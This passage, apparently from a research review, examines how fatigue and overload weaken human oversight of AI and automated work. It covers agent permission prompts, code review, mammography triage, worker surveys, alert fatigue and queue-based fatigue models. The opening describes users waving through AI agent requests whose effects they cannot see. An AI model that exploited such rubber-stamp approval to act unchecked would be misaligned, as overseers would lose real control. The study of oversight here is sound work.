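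*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with AI agents and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the user couldn't tell from the request what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains, which even a rested and suspicious reviewer can't judge without seeing it.

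### Code review after output doubled

A programmer reviewing a pull request can read the whole change and ask for corrections, unlike someone who clicks through permission requests. But a study by He and colleagues, which followed 802 developers at a software company, found that as output grew, the share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell by almost half.

Although the share of changes with a comment fell, there were so many more changes that the total number with a comment rose by about two-thirds, slightly faster than the number of reviewers. On average, reviewers were still commenting on about as many changes as before and approving the additional ones without comment, much as clinicians seemed to do with reminders. This pattern fits a limit on reviewers' time at least as well as exhaustion, since reviewers who were wearing out should have commented on fewer changes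 than before.

Other signs suggest that reviewers were short of time. The typical change grew from 35 to 61 lines, while the number of changes per reviewer doubled. Among changes that received human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours from first commit to merging at the worst point, up from about 63 before the surge. That figure was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by letting more work bypass its human reviewers. AI review tools examined 19 percent of changes at the start and 84 percent by the end.

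Reviewers scrutinised AI-written code rather than simply approving it. He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging.

As review became thinner, reversals fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, because reversals per developer grew 1.4-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. But a reversal happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of patching it. Undoing a change gets harder once other code depends on it, so a fault found after three months is more likely to be patched. Reversal counts also exclude code that works today but that nobody understands well enough to change safely next year.

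Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. They also checked whether developers had to repair their own AI-written changes. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have just been busier. This check misses fixes made by other developers. The results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence about gradual damage.

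In public projects, automation is also linked to less human review, though the cause is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds that people reviewed fewer than 30 percent of the changes from contributors it calls "fleet operators", compared with about 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI. But people reviewed only about half of the fleet operators' changes in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so part of the gap reflects who these contributors are or what they work on.

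### AI triage in Swedish breast screening

Software can also reduce reviewers' workload by identifying cases that need less human attention. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI system scored each mammogram for risk, used the score to send it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them.

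*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a trial in which AI support reduced screen-reading workload by 44.2 percent. Radiologists with AI support also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

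*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial had set out to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and narrowly did. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent without, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

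Reduced fatigue among radiologists could partly explain the higher sensitivity, but the trial can't show this. Every radiologist with a lighter load also had the AI system's marks on suspicious areas, and those marks alone could have produced the whole gain.

The 44 percent reduction came almost entirely from dropping second readings. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90 percent of the mammograms in the AI group were read by only one radiologist. For 1,000 women, that works out to about 1,100 readings (900 mammograms read once and 100 read twice) instead of 2,000. A person still read every mammogram, so the easy cases stayed in the queue but appeared once instead of twice.

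Triage still changed the mix of cases. The riskiest tenth of mammograms made up 10 percent of all readings when every mammogram was read twice, and 18 percent with triage. Most women also lost the protection of a second reader, so the reassuring English result on case order may not apply to them.

### Whether the remaining cases are harder

If an AI system decided the easy cases alone, human reviewers would have fewer cases, but each would probably take longer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women in Germany and 119 radiologists, who could choose whether to use an AI system. The system tagged mammograms that looked clearly normal, but radiologists still read them. It tagged 59 percent of mammograms in the group with AI support. Radiologists spent an average of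 39 seconds on a tagged mammogram and 67 seconds on any other.

As a rough estimate from these times, if radiologists stopped reading the tagged mammograms, they would have 59 percent fewer cases but spend only about 46 percent less time reading, because the average case would take 67 seconds instead of 50. If their employer then restored the old number of cases per day, they would spend about a third more time reading than before.

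The true difference in difficulty may be smaller than the reading times suggest. Radiologists could see the tags, so they may have read tagged mammograms faster because they trusted the AI system, not because the images were easier. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times without AI support, so the study has no baseline for comparison. Time is also an incomplete measure of effort, since a minute spent on a doubtful shadow may be more tiring than a minute spent on two clear images.

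Removing the easy cases from a queue could help reviewers stay attentive, because more of the remaining cases would contain something to find. In the AI-supported group, radiologists and the system together found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms, or about one in 7,700, compared with one in 64 among the rest. Someone who read only tagged mammograms might go for months without seeing a cancer, and people in vigilance experiments become reluctant to report anything under similar conditions. Removing the tagged mammograms would raise the rate in the queue from 6.4 to 15.7 cancers per 1,000.

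The same system showed a warning requesting a second look when a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious. This happened for fewer than 1 percent of the women. Radiologists accepted 48 percent of these warnings, whereas clinicians in New York accepted 19 percent of their reminders. About one warning in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. The two settings differ in many ways, but the difference in acceptance fits the overload hypothesis, since the warnings were rare and informative.

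Neither the Swedish nor the German results show how accuracy changes over a session of mostly difficult cases. Longer reading times could tire radiologists sooner, while more frequent cancers could keep them alert. Which effect is stronger may depend on how many cases they read before a break. Either way, the number of cases is a poor measure of cumulative workload once triage has changed the mix of easy and difficult cases.

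## What workers report about overseeing AI

An approval log can't show whether a reviewer was exhausted, rushed or rightly confident, so some researchers have asked reviewers directly. Many reviewers say that checking AI output wears them out. Their answers are good evidence of how they feel and which tasks they blame, but they can be wrong about what causes their fatigue, and they can't report errors they didn't notice.

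### The "brain fry" survey

The best-known figures come from a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies, described in the *Harvard Business Review* article *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026). *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that 14 percent of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Some described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches.

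Because the question used the word "ever", one bad afternoon counts as much as one every week. Respondents also had to judge what caused their fatigue, and they could get it wrong. A worker exhausted by correcting AI drafts would answer no if they blamed the deadline, and a worker who slept badly might answer yes because they blamed the AI.

According to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload than those whose jobs involved little.

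The size of these differences is hard to interpret because the percentages depend on where the rating scale starts. Suppose people rate their effort from 1 to 5, and the average is 3.0 with little oversight and 3.42 with a lot, which is 14 percent higher. If the same five answers were numbered 0 to 4, the averages would be 2.0 and 2.42, a difference of 21 percent.

It is also unclear which kind of oversight tired people. ITPro describes the tiring work as directly overseeing AI agents, but Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, gives the example of reading and interpreting text from a language model. Other researchers separate the sources of strain. In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), 310 participants reported mental strain, which the researchers divided into difficulty with the volume of AI output and exhaustion from checking it repeatedly. *Human Oversight and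 Overload* (2026) distinguishes software engineers' work of assuring quality from the mental effort of sifting through suggestions and prompting again. Shorter outputs might reduce the strain from volume without making each claim easier to verify.

Workers in BCG's survey who did a lot of oversight may have had harder jobs to begin with, since the researchers didn't assign levels of oversight. Workers who felt that AI had increased their workload were also more likely to report brain fry. Bedard and colleagues suggest that oversight and a heavier workload combine, because employees then have to pay attention to more outcomes in the same time. If so, some of the fatigue they attribute to oversight may come from having too much to do.

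Rates of brain fry were 26 percent in marketing, 19 percent in human resources, 18 percent in software development and 6 percent in legal departments. But the 1,488 people were divided among many departments, so the groups were small. With 100 AI users in a department, a rate of 19 percent would have a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the one-point difference between human resources and software development could easily be due to chance.

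### Errors that workers remember

News reports give conflicting figures for the effects of brain fry. UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026) reports that workers with brain fry had 33 percent more decision fatigue, 11 percent more minor errors and 39 percent more major errors than those without it. The Decoder gives the same figure for major errors. ITPro, however, gives 39 percent as the figure for wanting to quit, and reports that a third of people with brain fry had decision fatigue, not that they had 33 percent more of it.

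Both uses of the 39 percent could be correct. Rogelberg reports that 34 percent of workers with brain fry intended to leave their company, compared with 25 percent of the others. That is a relative increase of 36 percent, and the unrounded figures could give 39 percent.

Whichever figure is right, it does not show that accuracy fell, because the workers reported their own errors, as Exame's *Brain fry* (2026) points out. People who remember a foggy day are likely to remember its mistakes too. Self-reports are especially unhelpful for review because the most important mistake is passing a faulty output without noticing. A reviewer who became less careful could miss more errors and remember fewer. BCG's summary nevertheless states that brain fry can increase employee errors.

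According to Exame, the researchers also acknowledge they don't know whether brain fry lasts or is a phase while people adjust to AI. Asking the same workers again a year later would help settle that, although those who had quit would be missing.

### Less burnout from handing over routine work

Bedard and colleagues also found that people who used AI to take over routine or repetitive tasks had lower burnout, though not necessarily less mental fatigue. The two can differ because burnout questionnaires mostly cover emotional and physical exhaustion from work, whereas brain fry is an overload of attention and memory. Gabriella Kellerman, one of the BCG researchers, told UNLEASH that the workers with brain fry did not have burnout. An employer who relied on a burnout questionnaire could therefore miss brain fry.

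It is less clear whether giving up routine work also makes people less mentally tired. Axios reports that it can reduce brain fry, but *AI promises to free workers from grunt work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports psychologists' view that people need mindless tasks to recover. The effect probably depends largely on how people use the time they save. Someone who stops formatting spreadsheets may be less tired if they go home earlier, but perhaps not if they spend that hour checking more AI output.

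A larger survey suggests that people can enjoy working with AI and also find it demanding. BCG's annual AI at Work survey (2026) covered 11,749 workers. Among regular AI users, 67 percent said AI had improved their job satisfaction and 41 percent reported a higher cognitive load, so at least 8 percent reported both.

BCG has a financial interest in AI. Its 2025 results attribute over 40 percent of revenue to AI- and technology-focused services, and AI services alone brought in 25 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026). This gives BCG little reason to exaggerate how tiring AI is, but its interest is a greater concern when it recommends remedies. Julie Bedard, a BCG partner, told Rogelberg that companies should redesign jobs and train people rather than eliminate AI, and BCG sells advice on fitting AI into businesses. The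 researchers did find less brain fry where managers provided training and support, but those managers may also set more reasonable workloads, which could explain the difference.

Adaptavist, a technology consultancy, surveyed 2,500 knowledge workers in several countries. Deutsche Wirtschafts-Nachrichten's *KI-Hype zu Ende?* reports that 39 percent of those in Germany say they spend more time checking and correcting AI output than they save by using AI. These workers may well be right, but they had to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

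### Burnout among radiologists

Two surveys of radiology staff in China used a standard burnout questionnaire. *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 6,726 of the 7,520 radiologists invited replied. The AI group consisted of radiologists who said they had used AI "regularly" or "consistently" to interpret images in the past year, and the comparison group of those who answered "never" or "infrequently". Radiologists counted as burnt out if they scored high on emotional exhaustion or on depersonalisation, a detached attitude towards patients.

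Radiologists in the AI group also worked longer hours and read more images, so Liu and colleagues weighted the answers to make the two groups more alike.

| | AI group, unweighted | Comparison group, unweighted | AI group, weighted | Comparison group, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt out | 42.9% | 37.3% | 40.9% | 38.6% |
| Median hours per week | 45 | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Median images per day | 131 | 100 | 120 | 112 |

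Weighting cut the gap in burnout from 5.6 to 2.3 percentage points, but the AI group still had somewhat more work. In the main statistical model, which also adjusted for a workload score, the odds of burnout were 20 percent higher in the AI group (95 percent confidence interval 10 to 30 percent). The score is coarse. It gives one point for a high number of images, no matter how high, so it can't fully account for differences in workload among busy radiologists.

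Liu and colleagues found that the odds of burnout among radiologists were 17 percent higher for regular users of AI and 39 percent higher for consistent users. This pattern suggests that more AI use leads to more burnout, but the busiest radiologists may also use AI the most, and the researchers acknowledge that burnout could itself lead radiologists to adopt AI. The association was stronger among radiologists with low acceptance of AI, whose odds of burnout were 2.5 times as high with consistent use. Having to use a tool they distrust may trouble these radiologists more than the amount of checking does.

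A smaller Chinese survey, *Burnout crisis in Chinese radiology* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. Among 522 radiologists and technicians questioned in 2024, those who had used AI for longer had slightly less burnout. The correlation was −0.112, so length of use accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in burnout. Fang and colleagues conclude that AI could significantly help to reduce burnout, but this correlation is far too weak to support that conclusion. People who found AI exhausting may also have stopped using it, which would lower the average burnout among long-term users.

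The two surveys could both be right, because one measured how often radiologists used AI and the other how long ago they had started. Heavy use might be tiring even if people get used to it over the years. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, suggest that length of use may explain part of the conflict, but judge the evidence inconclusive. They also describe a strain that has more to do with legal risk than tiredness. Some radiologists now explain in their reports why they think an AI alert is a false alarm, because a missed abnormality looks worse in court if the AI had flagged it.

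Neither survey can show how fatigue develops over a day's reading. Burnout results from chronic stress, so whether a radiologist is burnt out doesn't show how tired they are at a given hour. The researchers also asked about using AI, which is a poor proxy for overseeing it, because a radiologist might use a program that measures a nodule and spend almost no time checking the result.

### Work that fills the breaks

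Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing a US technology company with 200 employees. She told Laura Counts, who writes for Berkeley's business school, that she also held more than 40 interviews. She asked people to go through their work and describe what had changed since they began using AI, and how they felt at the end of the day. Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, an associate professor of management at Berkeley, have written about the unfinished study in *Harvard Business Review*.

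According to ITPro's *AI isn’t making work easier, it’s intensifying it*, one company offered everyone AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, and ran AI processes in the background while doing other work. Some of the extra work fell on software engineers, who had to review code that colleagues in other roles had produced with AI.

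Disappearing breaks make time on task harder to measure. The mammography researchers in England treated a gap of 20 minutes between decisions as a break. By that rule, an office worker's lunch hour spent prompting an AI agent would count as rest.

When people talked to Ye about prompting and experimenting, they described momentum and new abilities, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. An employer who asked for hourly ratings might therefore get positive answers all day from someone who felt drained that evening.

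Rogelberg writes that the heavier workload at the company led to more burnout and made work less efficient in the long run. Ye was more cautious, telling Counts that constant switching and less recovery can impair judgement and increase errors over time. The study covered one company and had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of AI from those of a busy year. Its strength is that Ye watched people work instead of relying only on what they remembered.

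### How junior doctors experience alerts

The interviews in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) help explain why reviewers can stop paying attention without feeling tired. Researchers from universities and hospitals in Australia interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten hospitals, for 33 minutes on average. They asked about alert fatigue by name, including what caused it and what harm it did. As far as the researchers know, none of the alerts came from AI systems.

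The doctors described three ways of failing to deal properly with alerts. Sometimes they did not notice an alert. Sometimes they recognised it from its title or layout and dismissed it without reading it, which one doctor called "mindless". Sometimes they tried to work out what an unclear alert meant and what to do about it. Many doctors did not feel fatigued by the alerts they dismissed at a glance. They found unclear alerts consistently tiring, because working them out took time and effort.

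A questionnaire about tiredness could give a misleading picture of safety, because a doctor who reads every alert might report exhaustion while one who clicks through them feels fine. Newton and colleagues suggest that dismissing alerts quickly may protect doctors from burnout. Quick dismissal is also sometimes justified, since a doctor may correctly recognise a familiar alert. The researchers recommend combining system records with doctors' own accounts, but someone would still have to check the dismissals to find out which were mistakes.

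The doctors complained about irrelevant alerts, repeated alerts and several arriving at once, which fits the findings from New York clinics. They rarely blamed the number of alerts alone. They also blamed pagers, emails and phone calls, so a hospital that counted only the alerts in its records system would underestimate the load. Some had seen colleagues miss doses or prescribe drugs to patients who were allergic to them. Such incidents show that harm can occur, but not how often or whether a rested doctor would have avoided it.

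Some doctors became more attentive after making an error or changing roles, then went back to clicking automatically. This looks more like habit than exhaustion, since a night's sleep would not have stopped it.

The doctors also reported, from memory, that alert fatigue varied within a shift. They said it was worse late at night and at the end of a shift, when work had piled up, but also at the very start, when they did not yet know enough about their patients to respond properly. A better handover might help with that early difficulty, but a break would not.

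## Mathematical models of a reviewer who tires and recovers

To know when a reviewer needs a break, a manager has to forecast fatigue from a record of work and rest. Engineers, production planners and sleep researchers have written equations for this. The mathematics is mostly sound, but there is much less evidence that people behave as the equations predict.

### A state that rises with work and falls with rest

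Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, describe a person working through a queue of tasks with a single number, x. It runs from 0 after a very long rest to 1 after a very long spell of unbroken work, and changes according to

dx/dt = (b − x) / τ

Here b is 1 while the person works and 0 while they rest, and the time constant τ sets how quickly x responds. If τ is 30 minutes, a rested reviewer's x rises from 0 to 0.63 after 30 minutes of work, falls to 0.45 after a 10-minute rest, and reaches 0.80 after another 30 minutes of work.

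In effect, x is a running average of how busy the person has been, with recent minutes counting most. Jog, La and colleagues (2019), in *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component*, note that engineers use the same kind of formula for the temperature of a radio transmitter. When applied to people, the formula is a convenient assumption rather than an empirical finding.

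The model also has a short memory. With τ at 30 minutes, x reaches 0.95 after 90 minutes of unbroken work and can hardly rise further, and an hour's lunch removes 86 percent of it. x is a poor measure of cumulative workload because it is much the same in the seventh hour as in the second. Raising τ to four hours would lengthen the memory, but a 10-minute break would then lower x by only 4 percent.

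### When to hold a task back

In this model, x determines the next task's duration, S(x). Savla and Frazzoli's *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators* uses the example S(x) = 229x² − 267x + 99 seconds, taken from an experiment with people supervising simulated unmanned vehicles. If tasks are short compared with τ, x settles near the share of time the person spends working, and they complete about 3,600x / S(x) tasks an hour.

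| Share of time spent working (x) | Seconds per task | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 28.8 | 50 |
| 0.58 | 21.2 | 99 |
| 0.66 | 22.5 | 105 |
| 0.80 | 32.0 | 90 |
| 1.00 | 61.0 | 59 |

The person works fastest at 0.58 but completes the most tasks at 0.66, because the extra working time more than makes up for the slightly slower pace. Without rest, the person would complete little more than half as many tasks.

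The curve also allows fatigue and slow work to reinforce each other. Suppose a task arrives every 40 seconds, or 90 an hour. With no backlog and x below 0.80, x drifts towards 0.54 and the reviewer keeps up easily. Above 0.80, slower work leaves less time to rest, which raises x and slows the work further. Past about 0.87, each task takes longer than 40 seconds and the queue grows without limit. If τ is 30 minutes, a rested reviewer would reach 0.80 after 48 minutes of clearing a backlog without a pause.

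Savla and Frazzoli propose a threshold policy, which releases a new task only when x is at or below a set level. The best level for this curve is about 0.66. When there is a backlog, the reviewer works for about 22 seconds, waits for about 12, and starts again. The equation treats all idle time as recovery, though few people would call 12 seconds a break.

Savla and Frazzoli prove that no policy can keep up with a faster stream of tasks than the threshold policy can. They consider a batch of n tasks in which x starts and ends at the same level. Any schedule for the batch can be cut up and rearranged into n cycles, each with one task and enough rest to bring x back to where that cycle began. If the fastest possible cycle takes T seconds, the batch takes at least nT seconds, so the queue must grow whenever tasks arrive more often than once every T seconds. The threshold policy reaches this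 limit because, during a backlog, every task starts at the level that gives the fastest cycle. When x is below the threshold, the reviewer works without enforced pauses until x reaches it, and the queue can grow by only a limited amount in the meantime.

The proof assumes identical tasks, evenly spaced arrivals, and a scheduler with access to both x and the curve S(x). It also requires S(x) to rise steeply enough at high x. If people never slowed down, holding tasks back would achieve nothing. The result concerns only queue length, so a policy could be optimal in this sense even if the reviewer missed half the errors.

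Savla and Frazzoli also prove that a person can keep up with more work if tasks vary in length than if they are all equally long. They conclude that equal pieces are the worst way to divide a large job. But in their model, the value of x at the start of a task sets the person's pace for the whole task. In their most extreme example, one task in 200 takes about 70 minutes, and the person works at their fastest pace throughout. The result is therefore not a sound basis for dividing up long reports.

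### Work and rest over a fixed period

Bastopcu and Ulukus (2018), in *Scheduling a Human Channel*, use the same equation to plan a fixed period with a known number of similar tasks. In their model, x does not affect the person's speed, but the planner keeps it between a set minimum and maximum. Spending t minutes on a task yields a value u(t), which rises with diminishing returns, and the planner tries to maximize the total.

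Diminishing returns favour dividing time evenly between drafts. If u(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10), giving two drafts 10 minutes each yields a total of 1.26, while giving one 15 minutes and the other 5 yields 1.17.

The best plan is to work without rest until fatigue, x, reaches the ceiling, then rest before each remaining task just long enough that x returns to the ceiling as the task ends. Rest is more effective when delayed because x falls in proportion to its level, so a minute's rest removes twice as much fatigue when x is 0.8 as when it is 0.4.

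With τ at 30 minutes and a ceiling of 0.8, a rested reviewer would work for 48 minutes and then need about three minutes' rest before each 10-minute task. Tasks of 30 minutes would need nearly 17 minutes' rest each. Many short breaks therefore work better under the equation, but only because it includes no penalty for stopping and starting. A reviewer who has to find their place in a contract after every pause would lose some of the benefit. The calculation also doesn't show where to set the ceiling, which a manager would most want to know.

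### How closely to inspect each item

In Naito's inequality, the institution decides how much time each item needs. Gupta and Srivastava (2022), in *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues*, make the depth of inspection a choice instead. Their example is an airport screener whose software recommends a careful inspection, a normal one, a rest, or skipping the item. A careful inspection earns more reward, but it takes longer and tires the screener faster, and every waiting item adds a cost. The software picks the action a with the highest value of

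R(s, a) + E[γ^t V(s′)]

Here s consists of the queue length and the screener's cognitive state, a single number that covers fatigue and workload. R is the immediate reward minus a penalty for waiting items, t is how long the action takes, and V(s′) is the value of the situation that follows. E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ, a number just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Because the formula includes V(s′), the delays that a careful inspection causes later count against it.

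In the simulations, the best policy is to inspect carefully when the queue is short and the screener's cognitive state is near its best level. As the queue grows, the policy changes to inspecting normally, then to resting if the screener is tired, and finally to skipping. Gupta and Srivastava prove that, under certain conditions, each change happens at a single queue length. When those conditions don't hold, the software may recommend skipping at one queue length and a normal inspection at a longer one, and reviewers would have little reason to trust its advice.

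In this model a tired screener is slower but no less accurate, since a careful inspection earns the same reward in any cognitive state. Skipping a bag takes a little time and forfeits the reward, no matter how dangerous the contents are. The model also assumes that software can measure the screener's cognitive state exactly from EEG or eye tracking, although classifiers trained on such signals often do poorly on new people and tasks. Gupta and Srivastava left experiments with people for later work.

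### Separate rates for tiring and recovering

Production planners often use fatigue curves that let people tire and recover at different rates:

Fatigue after t minutes of work = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−λt)

Fatigue after r minutes of rest = F₀e^(−μr)

F₀ is the fatigue at the start of the spell, from 0 to 1, λ is the rate of tiring and μ is the rate of recovery. If both rates equal 1/τ, these are the same curves as in the queue model. One version, the Learning-Forgetting-Fatigue-Recovery model, adds the effects of practice. Workers get faster with repetition, but a long break reduces their skill as well as their fatigue.

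The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of whether the two rates differ. Sixteen people assembled wooden wall panels while counting down in sevens, and regularly switched to searching a screen for a target. They worked for an hour, rested for half an hour, then repeated both. On a scale from 0 to 150, the fitted average for mental effort rose from about 40 to 56 over an hour of work, then fell to about 15 within ten minutes of rest.

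The fitted recovery rate was 0.21 per minute, so the part of the rating that rest could remove halved every 3.3 minutes. The rate of tiring was too uncertain to use, and a straight line fit the ratings over the working hour about as well as a curve. The recovery rate matters a great deal for planning breaks. A 10-minute rest lowers a reviewer's fatigue from 0.63 to 0.45 in the queue model with τ at 30 minutes, but to 0.08 at the fitted rate.

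However, idle people will report little effort whether or not they are ready to work again. In the second hour, ratings started lower than in the first but rose by about 13 points more. Participants may have got used to the task while carrying over some fatigue that their ratings at rest did not show. They also differed a lot in where their ratings started and how fast they rose, so the average curve would be a poor guide to any one person.

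### Sleep and the body clock

None of these equations includes sleep. Airlines and other employers with night shifts use a different family of models, which forecast alertness from time awake, the body clock and past sleep. A well-known example is the three-process model, which the sleep researchers Torbjörn Åkerstedt and Simon Folkard developed. Leaving out the grogginess just after waking, its main equations are

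Alertness = H + C

H = 2.4 + (H₀ − 2.4)e^(−0.0353t)

C = 2.5 cos(2π(k − 16.8) / 24)

H falls with the number of hours awake, t, from a level H₀ of about 14 after a good night's sleep. C follows the body clock and depends on k, the time on a 24-hour clock, peaking late in the afternoon. Someone who wakes at 7 am scores 12.1 at 9 am and 13.0 at 5 pm. If they stay up for a night shift, they score 5.2 at 5 am, well into the range where people struggle to stay awake.

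These scores fit the finding that radiologists made more errors at night despite lighter work. But the equations don't include the amount of work, so checking 300 reports doesn't change a reviewer's score, and neither does taking a short break.

Sleep debt is harder to model. In the model, H falls to about 9.0 after 16 hours awake. Eight hours in bed restore it to 14.1 and five hours to 13.5, and further five-hour nights lower it only slightly more. But people's reactions keep slowing over many short nights, so some later models add a slower process that lets the debt build up. Planners also usually have to estimate when people slept, and the forecasts are more accurate for a group's average than for one person.

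### What the models leave out

| Model | Time scale | Case difficulty | Differences between people | Motivation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue with a threshold | Minutes to about two hours | Length of task only | Needs a curve and τ for each person | Left out | Same rate as tiring |
| Work and rest under a ceiling | One fixed period | All tasks alike | Needs a τ and ceiling for each person | Left out | Same rate as tiring |
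| Choice of inspection depth | Minutes to hours | All tasks alike | Needs settings for each person | Assumes people follow the advice | During rest, at a set rate |
| Fatigue and recovery curves | Work spells and breaks | Can use a rate for each kind of task | Can use rates for each person | Left out | Has its own rate |
| Sleep-based roster models | Days and nights | Left out | Usually an average person | Left out | Sleep only |

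A planner could combine a sleep-based model with a fatigue curve to account for both the reviewer's sleep and the time spent reviewing, but someone would have to find out how the two effects interact. They may not be additive, since a long session could be much harder after a short night's sleep.

These equations leave out motivation, which is a serious gap. None of them could reproduce the jump in detection that Mackworth saw after a telephone call, without any rest. They also don't separate discrimination from the decision threshold, so if a model is fitted to the number of errors a reviewer flags, a justified rise in the threshold could look like fatigue.

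### The Yerkes–Dodson law

The queue models get their U-shaped curve from the Yerkes–Dodson law, the claim that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal. Savla and Frazzoli call it a well-known empirical law. The original experiment, which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published in 1908, did not measure arousal, workload or human performance.

Yerkes and Dodson trained mice to enter a white box instead of a black one, giving them an electric shock when they chose wrongly. They varied the strength of the shock and how easy the boxes were to tell apart. The mice learned faster with stronger shocks when the difference was obvious, but a moderate shock worked best when it was subtle. Each condition had only a few mice, and the experiment measured how fast they learned, not how well they did a task they already knew.

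Later psychologists replaced the strength of the shock with arousal, and engineers then replaced arousal with workload. According to *Task Allocation Policies for State Dependent Queues* (Siew, 2011), some researchers make that last step by linking arousal to stress from things like a growing backlog, while others link it to how busy the person has recently been. If a reviewer returns from an hour's lunch to find 100 drafts waiting, arousal is high by the first definition and low by the second, so the same law supports opposite predictions.

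Evidence from workplaces gives the law only weak support. Studies of job stress have found a steady fall in performance as stress rises more often than a peak at moderate stress. People supervising simulated unmanned vehicles haven't always performed worse when they had very little to do, partly because they find ways to keep busy. The law is also hard to disprove, because a researcher who finds only a rise or only a fall can say all the participants were on one side of the peak.

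Breast screening offers a rough check on the queue model. In the model, with the curve above and τ at 30 minutes, a person who works without a break starts to slow down after 26 minutes and takes nearly three times as long per task after two hours. Reading mammograms is a different task from supervising vehicles, so the numbers needn't match, but the English readers sped up over a similar period instead of slowing down.

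### Tests on people

Researchers have fitted parts of the queue model to human data. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings simulated a person in charge of several vehicles and measured workload as the share of time that person was busy. In their experiment, busier operators left vehicles waiting longer, and the simulation matched the data better when it included this relationship. That supports using busy time in a model, but it doesn't show that performance follows a U-shape or recovers at a particular rate.

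Another problem with the curve in the worked example is that it pools decisions from different operators. Slow operators spend more of their time busy, so some of the long decision times at high x may come from them rather than from operators slowed down by the work.

*A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators* (Savla and Frazzoli, 2012) reports preliminary evidence that the approach suits human operators. Siew tested the threshold policy more directly, in a pilot study with 26 people. They answered multiple-choice word analogies for 45 minutes, while software held back each question until x fell to a threshold. The threshold was 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.8 over the first 30 minutes. For the last 15 minutes, the software chose a threshold for each person based on their times and errors. Siew set τ to 150 seconds for everyone instead of estimating it, partly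 so that x would change enough in a short experiment.

The software could set a personal threshold for only 16 people. For 13 of them, it set the threshold to reduce the time per question, and they answered about 20 percent faster on average than at the 0.8 threshold. But ten of the 13 made more errors, and the average error rate for all 13 rose by about 11 percentage points, so they may have traded accuracy for speed. For the other three, the software set the threshold to reduce errors, but two of them made more.

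Even the gain in speed is doubtful. The software selected these 13 because their times seemed to follow a U-shape, and all but one had been slower at 0.8 than at 0.7. Some of them were probably slow at 0.8 by chance and would have sped up afterwards under any policy. Nine of the 13 were slower with their personal threshold than at 0.7. Siew had no comparison period without the policy and presents the work only as a pilot study.

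Participants complained mainly of boredom and tiredness, and many found the waits irritating. Many assumed that a long wait meant the next question was loading, so they spent longer on each answer in the hope of waiting less. The software counted the extra time as work, which raised x and made the next wait longer. Siew had also worked out a version of the policy with two thresholds, which lets a person do several tasks in a row before a longer rest, but did not test it.

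## Cumulative workload as a cost in deciding when to ask a person

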